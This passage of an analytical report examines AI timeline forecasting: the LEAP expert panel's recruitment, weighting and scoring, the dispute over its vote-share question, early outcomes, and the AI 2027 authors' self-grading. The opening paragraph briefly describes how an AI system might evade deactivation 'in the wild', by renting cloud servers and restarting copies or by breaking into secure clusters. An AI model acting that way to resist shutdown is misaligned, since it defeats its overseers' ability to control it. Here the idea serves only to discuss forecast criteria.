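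The METR question has a similar problem. Another reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the forum LessWrong, asked what an AI system would have to do to evade deactivation "in the wild". It might only need to rent servers from several cloud companies and restart itself whenever one copy went down, or it might have to break into secure computing clusters, which is far harder. The resolution criteria let the project running the tests set the standard for success, so the answer may depend on how METR designs the tests.

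Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same result. "Gus", a sceptic, would raise his forecast from 0.5% to 5% if METR found the three abilities, because that would suggest developers were building systems they could not easily control. "Ume", from the concerned group, would drop from 60% to 3%, because a dangerous system would probably hide such abilities and only a well-behaved one would demonstrate them. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that people may be imagining different events when they answer conditional questions, and think better wording would reduce the problem but not remove it.

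Some of the conditional forecasts were also unstable. One question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median forecast of catastrophe if both disasters happened was 37%. Their median was 17%, below their starting median, when they spent an hour on a version with the same thresholds.

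## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: who is on it and how it can be divided

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, a monthly survey, in June 2025. For the panel, the institute looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult about AI, whereas the organisers of the adversarial collaboration picked eleven people for each side of an argument about risk. The institute did not directly consider timelines when inviting people, so anyone who wants a short-timeline group has to find it among those who accepted.

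The panel is still promising because the same people keep answering new questions. Each survey has five or six questions, and the institute plans to run a survey every month for at least three years. A member who answers every survey would forecast on about 200 questions in three years, compared with at most eleven in the AI Digest survey.

### Four expert communities

Murphy and colleagues drew up separate invitation lists for four communities:

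- Computer scientists: the most-cited AI authors in each age band, and authors of the top-rated papers at leading conferences.
- Economists: widely cited authors on AI and technology, people who attended conferences on the economics of AI, and members of the US Economic Experts Panel, a standing poll of prominent economists.
- Industry: contributors to leading AI models, and staff at AI companies that had raised a lot of money.
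- Policy: research staff at institutions such as RAND, Brookings and GovAI.

They also invited people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom joined. The organisers expanded their own first lists because those did not produce enough members.

| Community | First list | Expanded list | Joined from the list | Share of expanded list | Final count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
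| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 1,773 | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The final count groups people by their current job, so a computer scientist who was listed because of her paper counts as industry if she now works for an AI company. It also includes 59 more people than the lists supplied, most of them probably referrals.

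People in industry were the hardest to recruit. LEAP pays experts $2,000 for a year of surveys, which may be too little to attract well-paid AI engineers. Only 20 of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Members also drop out. The number of experts who completed a survey fell by 23% from the first survey to the second, and by another 4% from the second to the third.

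### Referrals

The organisers also let invitees recommend other experts. Murphy and colleagues report that these recommendations added 172 people to the invitation list.

Whom people recommend can greatly change a panel's mix of views. Suppose 10 of 100 members have short timelines and every member recommends four people. If they all recommend only people who share their view, 40 of the 400 recommendations will be for people with short timelines, the same 10% as before. If they all recommend two people who share their view and two who don't, half of the 400 will be for people with short timelines, with 20 coming from the 10 members who have short timelines and 180 from the other 90.

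Real referrals are unlikely to follow either pattern exactly, because people recommend colleagues for many reasons that have nothing to do with timelines.

People who were referred also had to qualify for one of the lists or have more than 1,000 academic citations (300 for PhD students and other junior researchers). This rule could exclude a well-known forecaster who writes mainly on blogs, but it removed only seven of the people who enrolled.

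### Weighting the answers

The experts who joined were similar in some respects to those invited. Half had more than ten years' experience, compared with 56% of invitees. The most-cited computer scientists on the panel averaged 120,000 citations, compared with 148,000 among those invited.

Respondents and invitees differed more in their affiliations. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. The organisers defined these ties broadly, counting anyone whose employer had ever received funding linked to the movement and anyone whose work focused on AI safety or catastrophic risks. Only 8% of respondents worked for one of the leading AI companies, compared with 18% of invitees. Having more people who work on AI risk probably makes the panel's timelines shorter, though having fewer company staff may make them longer.

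Murphy and colleagues correct for such differences by *raking*, a standard polling method that counts some people's answers more heavily than others'. To reduce the share of people with ties to effective altruism from 28% to the target of 14%, they give each of those people a weight of 0.14/0.28 = 0.5 and everyone else a weight of 0.86/0.72 ≈ 1.19. Weighting only to raise the share of staff at the leading AI companies from 8% to 18% would give those staff a weight of 0.18/0.08 = 2.25 and everyone else a weight of 0.82/0.92 ≈ 0.89.

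Adjusting for employer changes the share with ties to effective altruism, so the procedure readjusts that share and repeats the cycle until every share is close to its target. The organisers also rake on age, experience, gender, continent and education, and give the four communities equal weight. In the first survey, the resulting weighted shares were 12% for effective altruism and 16% for leading AI companies.

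The weights barely changed the panel's median forecasts. For each forecast, the researchers subtracted the unweighted median from the weighted one and divided the difference by the standard deviation of people's answers. Among experts, the typical change was zero in each of the first three surveys, and changes ranged from −0.38 to +0.28 standard deviations.

A stable median does not guarantee a stable short-timeline group, because the median depends on the middle of the panel and the group comes from one end. Suppose a panel of 100 has 28 people with ties to effective altruism, of whom 14 expect AGI by 2035, and 72 others, of whom 8 do. The short-timeline group is then 22% of the panel. With the weights for effective altruism above, it falls to:

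0.14 × (14/28) + 0.86 × (8/72) ≈ 17%

The group's share has fallen by almost a quarter, even though the panel's median year may have hardly moved. Nearly two-thirds of the group's members have ties to effective altruism, compared with under a fifth of everyone else. If the group turned out to be more accurate, researchers would need to check whether its timelines explained its accuracy or whether people who work on AI risk follow the technology more closely.

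Weights also cannot correct for differences the organisers did not measure. If economists who expect rapid progress were keener to join than other economists of the same age, experience and so on, the weighted panel would still have too many of them.

### Two parts to the AGI question

The AGI question in LEAP's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, is the most direct way to find members with short timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked in which year this would happen, if it did. The median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters, and the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

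A researcher could set a cut-off on the conditional year or on the overall probability of AGI by some date. These cut-offs can select different people, as two invented respondents, Farah and Hugo, show. Farah doubts that AI will ever master every non-physical occupation, as the definition requires, but thinks that if it does, it will be soon. Hugo is almost sure that AI will master them all but expects it to take longer.

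| | Farah | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 30% | 96% |
| If it happens, 25% chance by | 2030 | 2035 |
| If it happens, 50% chance by | 2035 | 2042 |
| If it happens, 75% chance by | 2045 | 2055 |
| Overall chance by 2035 | 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% | 0.96 × 0.25 = 24% |

A cut-off of "median year 2035 or earlier" selects Farah but not Hugo, while "at least a 20% chance by 2035" does the reverse. An expert who gave the panel's median answer to every part would meet neither cut-off, with a conditional median of 2050 and less than a 20% chance by 2035.

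The overall probability is closer to what people usually mean by a short timeline. Hugo's reaches 50% in about 2043, but Farah's never does. Although her 2035 looks early, she thinks AGI will probably not arrive this century, and she would have good reason to plan for a world without it. In an extreme case, someone who gave AGI a 1% chance could join the short-timeline group just by adding that it would have to arrive by 2030.

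Using the overall probability takes only slightly more work. Researchers can multiply each person's two answers, as in the table, and estimate the probability for years between those the person gave. Reporting accuracy under both cut-offs would then show whether the result depends on people like Farah and Hugo.

Because the answer depends on a panel vote, a member who expects AGI in 2031 but thinks colleagues will take years to admit it has arrived should give a date after 2031.

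#### When people join the group

The timing of the selection question matters too, because LEAP first asked about AGI dates in spring 2026, after members had been forecasting for almost a year. Suppose two members had the same timeline in 2025, but one forecast rapid progress on that year's tests and the other forecast slow progress. If progress is rapid, the first may decide that she understands the technology well and bring her AGI date forward. A study that grouped members by their 2026 dates and then scored their 2025 forecasts would find that people with short timelines had been more accurate, partly because being right had shortened their timelines.

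In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked LEAP members how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On the scale it used, level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But about a quarter of participants changed their answer by more than one level, 15% upward and 11% downward. If AGI dates change as much, a group chosen by those dates one year could have rather different members the next.

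The simplest safeguard is to fix the groups before anyone makes the forecasts that will be scored. If the groups are based on the spring 2026 AGI dates, that means scoring only forecasts from later surveys.

### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

The first LEAP survey, in summer 2025, had a question that might identify people with short timelines earlier. The question described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own.

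On average, experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% probability and the slow one 28%, leaving about half for the moderate one. A quarter of the experts gave the rapid scenario 30% or more, and researchers could treat that quarter as the short-timeline group.

However, the question asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for reality, not how likely each scenario was. Murphy and colleagues at first reported the answers as probabilities. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that these are different quantities, and that many respondents probably misread such a long and complicated question. The LEAP team corrected the wording of its report but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

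The difference is important for selecting individuals. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will progress rapidly, in which case 90% of panelists will say so. Otherwise, she expects only 5% to choose the rapid scenario. If she averages over the two possibilities, she should answer:

0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5%

If she gives the result she thinks most likely, she should answer 5%. A 30% cut-off would include or exclude her depending on how she read the question, even though her beliefs about AI are the same either way.

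The public's answers also suggest that the question measures something other than expected speed. On average, the public gave the rapid scenario 26%, slightly more than the experts did. But on forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly implies faster progress, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in only 21%.

Even if members gave a plain probability for the rapid scenario, dividing the panel by it would produce a different group from dividing it by the AGI question. The institute describes the rapid scenario as one in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, while its definition of AGI covers only non-physical work. A member who expects software to master office jobs by 2030, but robots to need another twenty years to master physical work, has a short AGI timeline but little reason to expect the rapid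 scenario soon. In the spring 2026 survey, members estimated when the rapid scenario would arrive, which avoids the confusion over vote shares, but the definitions still differ.

LEAP's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, used the scenarios differently, asking each member for some forecasts twice, once assuming slow progress by 2030 and once assuming rapid progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expected the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 after slow progress and $70 billion after rapid progress. Because the same people made both forecasts, the gap between these figures does not show how members with short timelines differ from the rest.

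### Schools of thought

The organisers also plan to look for schools of thought within the panel, meaning sets of members whose answers follow a similar pattern across many questions. One common method is *k-means clustering*. Researchers put the answers to every question on the same scale and choose a number of groups, say three. The algorithm starts with three provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its members' answers. It repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group.

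Clustering members by many answers makes the result less sensitive to the wording of any one question. The AI Impacts experiments showed that wording can move a person's forecast date by decades. Clustering can also find groups that a division into early and late would hide. For example, some members may expect AI to solve very hard mathematics problems by 2030 but to assist with few working hours, because businesses are slow to change. They could form a separate group from members who forecast high values for both and members who forecast low values for both.

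The experts disagree enough to make such an analysis worthwhile. A quarter of them think at least half of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040 will come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter think 10% or less will. Across all questions that asked for ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty.

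That near-even split also suggests that the boundaries between schools could be blurred. On the share of US working hours that AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of the experts gave best guesses between 9% and 30%. Individual experts' own ranges were about as wide, with a median 25th percentile of 9% and a median 75th percentile of 28%. So a typical expert considers the best guesses of both the low and the high camps quite plausible.

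Members of a cluster that forecasts fast progress might share high forecasts for the next few years but disagree about AGI, so researchers would need to check when each cluster's members expect AGI before calling it a short-timeline group. They would also need to score the clusters on different questions from the ones they used to form them. If a cluster consists of people who gave high forecasts on ten tests, and AI then does very well on those tests, the cluster will score well almost automatically because researchers chose its members for those forecasts.

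Profession is a poor substitute for timeline as a way to divide the panel, though it is easier to use. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of the four expert communities on 68 forecasts about AI progress and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. They found no clear sign that industry members expected faster progress than economists, although comparisons between groups this small could miss modest differences.

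The gap between experts and superforecasters is not a reliable guide either. In the 2025 surveys, superforecasters expected less progress than experts much more often than the reverse. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast.

### How many members have early dates

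When Epoch AI split the AI Digest respondents at 2030, half were in the early group. LEAP's experts give much later dates, so the same cut-off would probably leave a small early group.

Published figures do not show how many experts have a median AGI date of 2035 or earlier. The number could be anything from a handful to several dozen. The "25% by 2039" in the institute's summary means that the typical expert, assuming AGI arrives this century, gives a 25% chance that it will have arrived by 2039. It is not the share of experts who expect AGI by that year.

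The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published separate accuracy scores for LEAP members who expect AGI early and those who expect it late, or to have chosen a cut-off date to divide them. Of the 264 people who answered both the first and eighth surveys, at most 60 were superforecasters, so at least 204 were experts. The table gives some idea of how precisely researchers could estimate the accuracy gap between early and late groups in a panel of this size. It covers three cut-off dates and measures the gap in standard deviations of members' overall scores.

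| Early group | Number of experts, early and late | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest tenth | 20 and 184 | ±0.46 |
| Earliest quarter | 51 and 153 | ±0.32 |
| Earliest half | 102 and 102 | ±0.27 |

A looser cut-off gives a more precise estimate, but the gap it measures is less interesting. With a panel median of 2050, the earliest half would include people who expect AGI in the late 2040s, and few would call those timelines short. As in the AI Digest comparison, the margins don't account for chance in which questions the organisers asked, although LEAP's long list of questions should reduce that effect over time.

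Adding superforecasters with early dates would enlarge the group, but the organisers recruited superforecasters for their past accuracy. If adding them raised the group's score, it would be hard to tell whether their timelines or their forecasting skill was the reason. Researchers could instead compare early and late members separately within the experts and within the superforecasters, though the superforecaster comparison would involve very few people.

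The other option is to recruit more people with short timelines. For the public sample, the organisers already made an extra effort to find Republicans over 50 and people with no more than a high-school education. They could do the same for experts who expect AGI by 2035, and give them lower weights when calculating the panel's overall forecasts. A larger early group would let researchers measure the gap in accuracy more precisely without loosening the cut-off.

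## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel: how forecasts are scored and the first outcomes

LEAP's organisers have published the rules they will use to score members, but do not appear to have published accuracy scores for any group of members. The rules affect how people answer and who will later look accurate. A few outcomes are now known, and they show that some of the panel's forecasts were too low.

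### Scores and prizes

Murphy and colleagues use a different score for each type of answer. They score probabilities with the Brier score and sets of quantiles with the S-score, the quantile loss described earlier. For a single best guess of a number, they square the difference between the guess and the true value.

Squared error rewards people for reporting the probability-weighted average of the outcomes they consider possible, which can be far from the outcome they consider most likely. If Kofi thinks a quantity has an 80% chance of being 10 and a 20% chance of being 60, squared error rewards him for reporting 20, even though he thinks 10 is most likely.

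Expected squared error if he reports 20: 0.8 × 10² + 0.2 × 40² = 400

Expected squared error if he reports 10: 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 50² = 500

So he should report 20, even though he is certain that 20 is wrong. A survey respondent could easily give a sincere answer of 10 instead, and would have a worse expected score.

Members get a fixed fee for each survey they complete, regardless of accuracy. Experts get $166.67, superforecasters $83.33 and members of the public $8. The organisers also offer prizes for accuracy, based on standardised scores, and for the best written explanations. Human and AI judges grade the explanations by criteria that the organisers keep secret so that members can't write to fit them. Many questions won't resolve until 2027 or 2030, so the accuracy prizes may influence busy experts less than the survey fee does.

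The organisers require members to answer all or almost all of the questions. People who join late can win prizes in proportion to the share of questions they answer. Murphy and colleagues promise that answering a question will never reduce anyone's chance of winning. A plain average of standardised scores would not guarantee this. A member who averages +0.5 over nine questions and then scores −1 on a tenth would drop to +0.35, so she would have done better to skip it. Separate prizes for each question would guarantee it, but the organisers have left the full formula to a later update.

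Some members skip questions because they have inside information. Skipping them is fair to the other members, but it could distort a comparison of timeline groups. If staff at AI companies tend to have short timelines and skip questions about their own employers' models, the short-timeline group will lose some of its best-informed answers.

### Questions that the panel settles

The organisers settle questions with outside data where they can. Where no data exist, they plan to ask the panel for its best estimate of the true value on the resolution date, and to score the original forecasts against that. They may also compare members' answers with one another, as in reciprocal scoring, but did not do so in the first three surveys.

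Other questions are about what panel members will think. In the second survey, the organisers asked what percentage of the expert members would agree, at the end of 2030, that hallucination, poor long-term memory and other weaknesses were still serious limitations of the best AI systems. They had compiled the list of weaknesses from members' answers to an open question in the first survey. A percentage suits this question because experts will probably still disagree about these weaknesses in 2030.

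In the eighth survey, panellists answer the AGI question with a probability instead of a share, and the question resolves as Yes or No, so the organisers can use a Brier score.

Members with short timelines can vote on whether their own forecasts came true. The result of any panel vote also depends on who is still there to vote. Suppose 20 members of a 100-person panel would describe AI progress as rapid in 2030 and the other 80 would not. If half of the 80 leave before the vote and all of the 20 stay, the share choosing "rapid" rises from 20% to 33% without anyone changing their mind.

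### The dispute over the 23%

Of the panel-vote questions, the one about slow, moderate and rapid progress caused the most trouble. The average forecast was that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, but the organisers first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, points out that a forecast of a vote share leaves out how sure the forecaster is. A member who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer, 30%, as a member who is 99% sure. Bouchard compares this to an election, where expecting a candidate to win 55% of the vote is different from giving him a 55% chance of winning.

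The blogger titotal distinguishes three questions that the organisers had conflated. Suppose Lena believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The first question is how likely rapid progress is, and she would answer 23%.

The second is how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice. If she thinks this has a 90% chance of happening when progress is rapid and a 20% chance when it is not, her answer is:

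0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The third question, the one the organisers asked, is what share of the panel will choose "rapid". Suppose she expects 85% of members to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% if it is not. Weighted by her 23% probability of rapid progress, her average is 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%. This is her best answer under squared error, the score that titotal says applies here.

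The same reasoning can be run backwards. Let s be the share a member forecasts, a the share she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and b the share she expects if it is not. If she reports her average, her probability of rapid progress is (s − b)/(a − b). An answer of 23% could then reflect very different beliefs:

| Share expected to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share expected if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
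|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |
| 85% | 20% | 5% |

The vote share generally equals the probability only if the member expects the whole panel to agree and to be right. Bouchard's counterexample meets this condition. Bouchard argues that if researchers asked what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted, anyone who thought an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. That is correct for someone who reports the most likely outcome, but the best answer under squared error is 51%. People can disagree much more about whether AI progress counts as rapid than about whether a volcano has erupted, so the panel is likely to split.

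In the corrected report, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The organisers made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel.

They still defend asking the question this way, because panelists in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, and a vote gives the organisers a definite number to score. The institute's Ezra Karger also argues that the wording separates a member's personal opinion from a forecast. If a stubborn member would call any state of AI "rapid", asking him what his colleagues will say is more useful than asking for his own view.

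titotal replies that one number cannot separate the two. A member who answers 50% may think rapid progress is as likely as not and trust the panel to recognise it, or may think the panel will answer more or less at random whatever happens. The suggested remedy is to ask for a plain probability as well, which the organisers could not score but which would show what members believe. The organisers could then score additional questions about the panel's vote.

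At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, has said he misread the question, and misreading it can also distort the scores. Suppose Marco and Lena have the same beliefs, but Marco thinks the organisers want a probability and answers 23%, while Lena reads the question correctly and answers 35%.

| Outcome | Share choosing "rapid" | Lena's squared error | Marco's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
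| Progress is not rapid (77% likely) | 20% | 15² = 225 | 3² = 9 |
| Progress is rapid (23% likely) | 85% | 50² = 2,500 | 62² = 3,844 |
| Expected | | 748 | 891 |

Lena's answer is better on average, but Marco has a 77% chance of beating her. The question will resolve only once, so Marco, who misunderstood it, will probably look like the better forecaster.

Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario includes a lot of progress. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. Members who expect less have no lower option, and calling this much progress "slow" may make the faster scenarios seem more plausible. A report co-author replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That disagreement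 is a problem for the 2030 vote, because members who can't agree on what AI can do today may not agree in 2030 either.

### The first outcomes

The table shows the latest published values for four LEAP questions. None of them is a final resolution.

| Question | Median forecast | Latest value | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | 33% | The final score could be higher |
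| Longest software task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours (May 2026) | A better model could raise it |
| US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's initial release on safety grounds | Experts and superforecasters: 50% chance by 2030 | No qualifying case by mid-June 2026 | Later government action |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | Experts $25 billion with slow AI progress, $31 billion with rapid | Nearly $21 billion (2025) | The 2026 total, and which scenario applies |

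#### Capability questions

LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming problems. In the fourth survey, in November and December 2025, the median expert forecast that the best score on its hard problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the panel's 2030 forecast about five years early. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the question will resolve at 33% or more, so the median forecast for 2026 was too low.

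The miss is less significant than it looks because the test set had only 15 problems. One reader of the institute's post pointed out that GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. The experts' 14% forecast corresponds to about two problems, so they were off by about three. When they made their forecasts, each of the four leading models had solved just one problem, though together they had solved three different ones. On a 15-problem test, a model that solves five could plausibly have an underlying success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%.

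Researchers can rank some members before the final value is known. The outcome must be at least 33%, so a median of 14% will have a larger loss than a median of 25%. But researchers cannot yet tell whether a forecast of 30% was better than one of 60%, because the year could still end at 35%, which is much closer to 30%, or at 70%, which is closer to 60%.

Forecasts of the length of software tasks that AI can complete may turn out similarly. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to do it. When the eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implied that the record would double about every seven months.

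On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months to go. The survey stayed open for another three days, so a few late respondents may have seen the result before they answered.

If the final record is well above all three medians, this question will provide little evidence about which group was most accurate. If the record is six hours, for example, the quantile loss on the median would be 1.25 for superforecasters, 1.3 for experts and 1.5 for the public. Differences between individual members would be more informative, since some of them probably forecast much longer tasks.

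Both questions are about a record, which normally only goes up, so early results can prove a forecast too low but not too high. As with the adversarial collaboration's questions, the forecasts can't be scored fairly until the deadlines.

One capability question has already passed its first deadline. In the first survey, members forecast the best FrontierMath score by 1 January 2026, starting from a record of 19%. Epoch AI used a score of 40.7% to settle the AI Digest's question for the end of 2025. LEAP's organisers also rely on Epoch AI's results, so they should settle LEAP's question at a similar value. The institute does not appear to have published members' accuracy scores on this question.

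A question from the fifth survey, in early 2026, shows that it can be hard to decide when AI has reached a milestone. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the organisers asked superforecasters when AI would beat their results on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. In July, the institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) treats this as probable parity.

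Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the institute compared steadily improving AI systems with human forecasts collected once, in 2024. Both commentators have a stake in the answer, since Good Judgment employs superforecasters and *Telling the Future* comes from a writer who works with a company that builds AI forecasters. Either way, matching superforecasters is not the same as beating them, so the announcement doesn't settle the question.

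#### Societal questions

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that one event nearly resolved a societal question. In the ninth survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute decided that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

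Members who expected governments to step in soon were arguably right about the politics, but their scores don't reflect this yet. If the order had come before the release, the question might have resolved years before the panel's median date.

The cybercrime forecasts will take even longer to score. The FBI's total for 2026 should be available in 2027, but researchers can't tell whether to score the slow-progress or the rapid-progress forecast until they know how fast AI has progressed by 2030. If progress is moderate, neither forecast will apply.

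#### What the outcomes imply for timelines

The institute has not reported any of these outcomes by timeline group. In the AI Digest survey, Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. If LEAP members follow the same pattern, those with short timelines were probably closer on LiveCodeBench Pro. But almost any forecast above the median was more accurate than the median on that one question, and the result would not show whether the same members overestimated progress on other questions.

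### Choosing people by their accuracy

Researchers can also start from accuracy by finding the people who have forecast best so far and then looking at what those people believe about AI. The institute plans to do this with LEAP members as questions resolve, and Murphy and colleagues have already tried a version of it with the public sample.

The researchers found past forecasts for 832 members of the public who had taken part in an earlier study. Those people had answered 24 questions about events less than six months away, such as how warm May 2025 would be in the United States and what Meta's share price would be at the end of that month. The researchers gave each person an S-score, split the sample into a more accurate half and a less accurate half, and compared the two halves on 68 LEAP forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress.

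| Result | Share of forecasts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 50% | 34 |
| More accurate half expected less progress | 28% | 19 |
| More accurate half expected more progress | 22% | 15 |

If the two halves had the same views, chance alone would produce significant differences on about three of the 68 forecasts at the usual 5% level. About 34 differed significantly, so the halves did disagree about particular topics. But neither half consistently expected faster AI progress than the other, since a split of 19 to 15 is about what 34 coin tosses would produce.

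The direction of the correlation depended on the subject. More accurate forecasters expected slower progress on applications such as drug discovery and self-driving taxis, and on AI helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. They also expected more investment in AI and more people using it for companionship. All the correlations were weak, between −0.20 and 0.27, so accuracy would account for at most about 7% of the variation in people's answers.

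Murphy and colleagues ran this test to check whether careless or confused respondents were distorting the public's forecasts. It is less useful for deciding whose timelines to trust. Someone can forecast the weather well without knowing much about AI, and forecasting a share price a few weeks ahead is mostly luck. With only 24 questions, many people probably ended up in the wrong half, which would hide some of the differences between skilled and unskilled forecasters. The comparison also used only the first three surveys, before the organisers asked anyone for an AGI date, so it cannot show whether the more accurate half had shorter timelines.

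Scoring people on AI questions would test more relevant knowledge, but a few shared surprises could again skew the scores. Suppose 25 people on a 100-person panel have short timelines, and AI does unexpectedly well on every test that year. If 15 of them are among the 25 most accurate forecasters, people with short timelines will make up 60% of that top group, compared with 25% of the panel. After a year of disappointing AI results, the same method could pick out mostly people with long timelines.

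The institute analyzed the 2022 tournament and found no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. Murphy and colleagues expect to test this much more precisely with LEAP as questions resolve in 2027 and 2030. They also plan to show members their accuracy and study whether this improves their later forecasts. That feedback could lead some members to change when they expect AGI, which is another reason to fix the timeline groups in advance.

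## The AI 2027 authors: named forecasters who grade themselves

Instead of using a panel, researchers can follow a few named people already known for short timelines. The best known are the *AI 2027* authors, who published detailed predictions and later graded them. Nobody selected these people by applying a cut-off date to their timelines, which differ by years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI agents are useful but unreliable in 2025 and automate much of its coding in 2026. Meanwhile, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects to catch up. In early 2027, OpenBrain's systems take over coding completely. By the end of that year they are superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The story then splits into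 two endings.

### Measuring the pace

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compare the scenario's measurable predictions with what happened. They express each result as a *pace of progress*, where 1 means that reality is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is moving half as fast. A simple way to reconstruct the measure is:

pace = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value)

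For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 in the scenario. The actual best score was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, so progress on this benchmark was about 0.19 times as fast as predicted (2.5/13).

Comparing times is easier for quantities that grow by a percentage each month. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had leading companies reaching $500 billion two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took six months, until October. OpenAI therefore grew at about 0.33 (2/6) times the predicted pace.

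Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so a plain average would have given that topic nearly half the weight. The AI Futures Project instead grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, or "roughly 65%" in the headline. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

A made-up example shows how the difference can arise. Suppose all seven computing predictions are on schedule and the eight predictions in the other four categories are at half speed. The average over predictions is (7 × 1 + 8 × 0.5)/15 ≈ 73%, while the average over the five categories is (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 60%.

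Lifland and Kokotajlo then move the scenario's dates later. The year 2027, in which the scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence, began 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. They divide both figures by 0.65 to get 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from about December 2027 to July 2029. Because they also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, they move the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

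This calculation is separate from the authors' forecast, though readers can easily confuse the two. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that after the self-assessment they had moved their estimate of AGI's likely arrival to between 2029 and 2032. That range is closer than the calculation to their personal medians for full coding automation, which were 2029 for Kokotajlo and the early 2030s for Lifland.

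### From 65% to between 70% and 90%

In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that newer data put the pace at "more like 75%". In August, they and Brendan Halstead gave a range of 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on the metrics and the averaging method.

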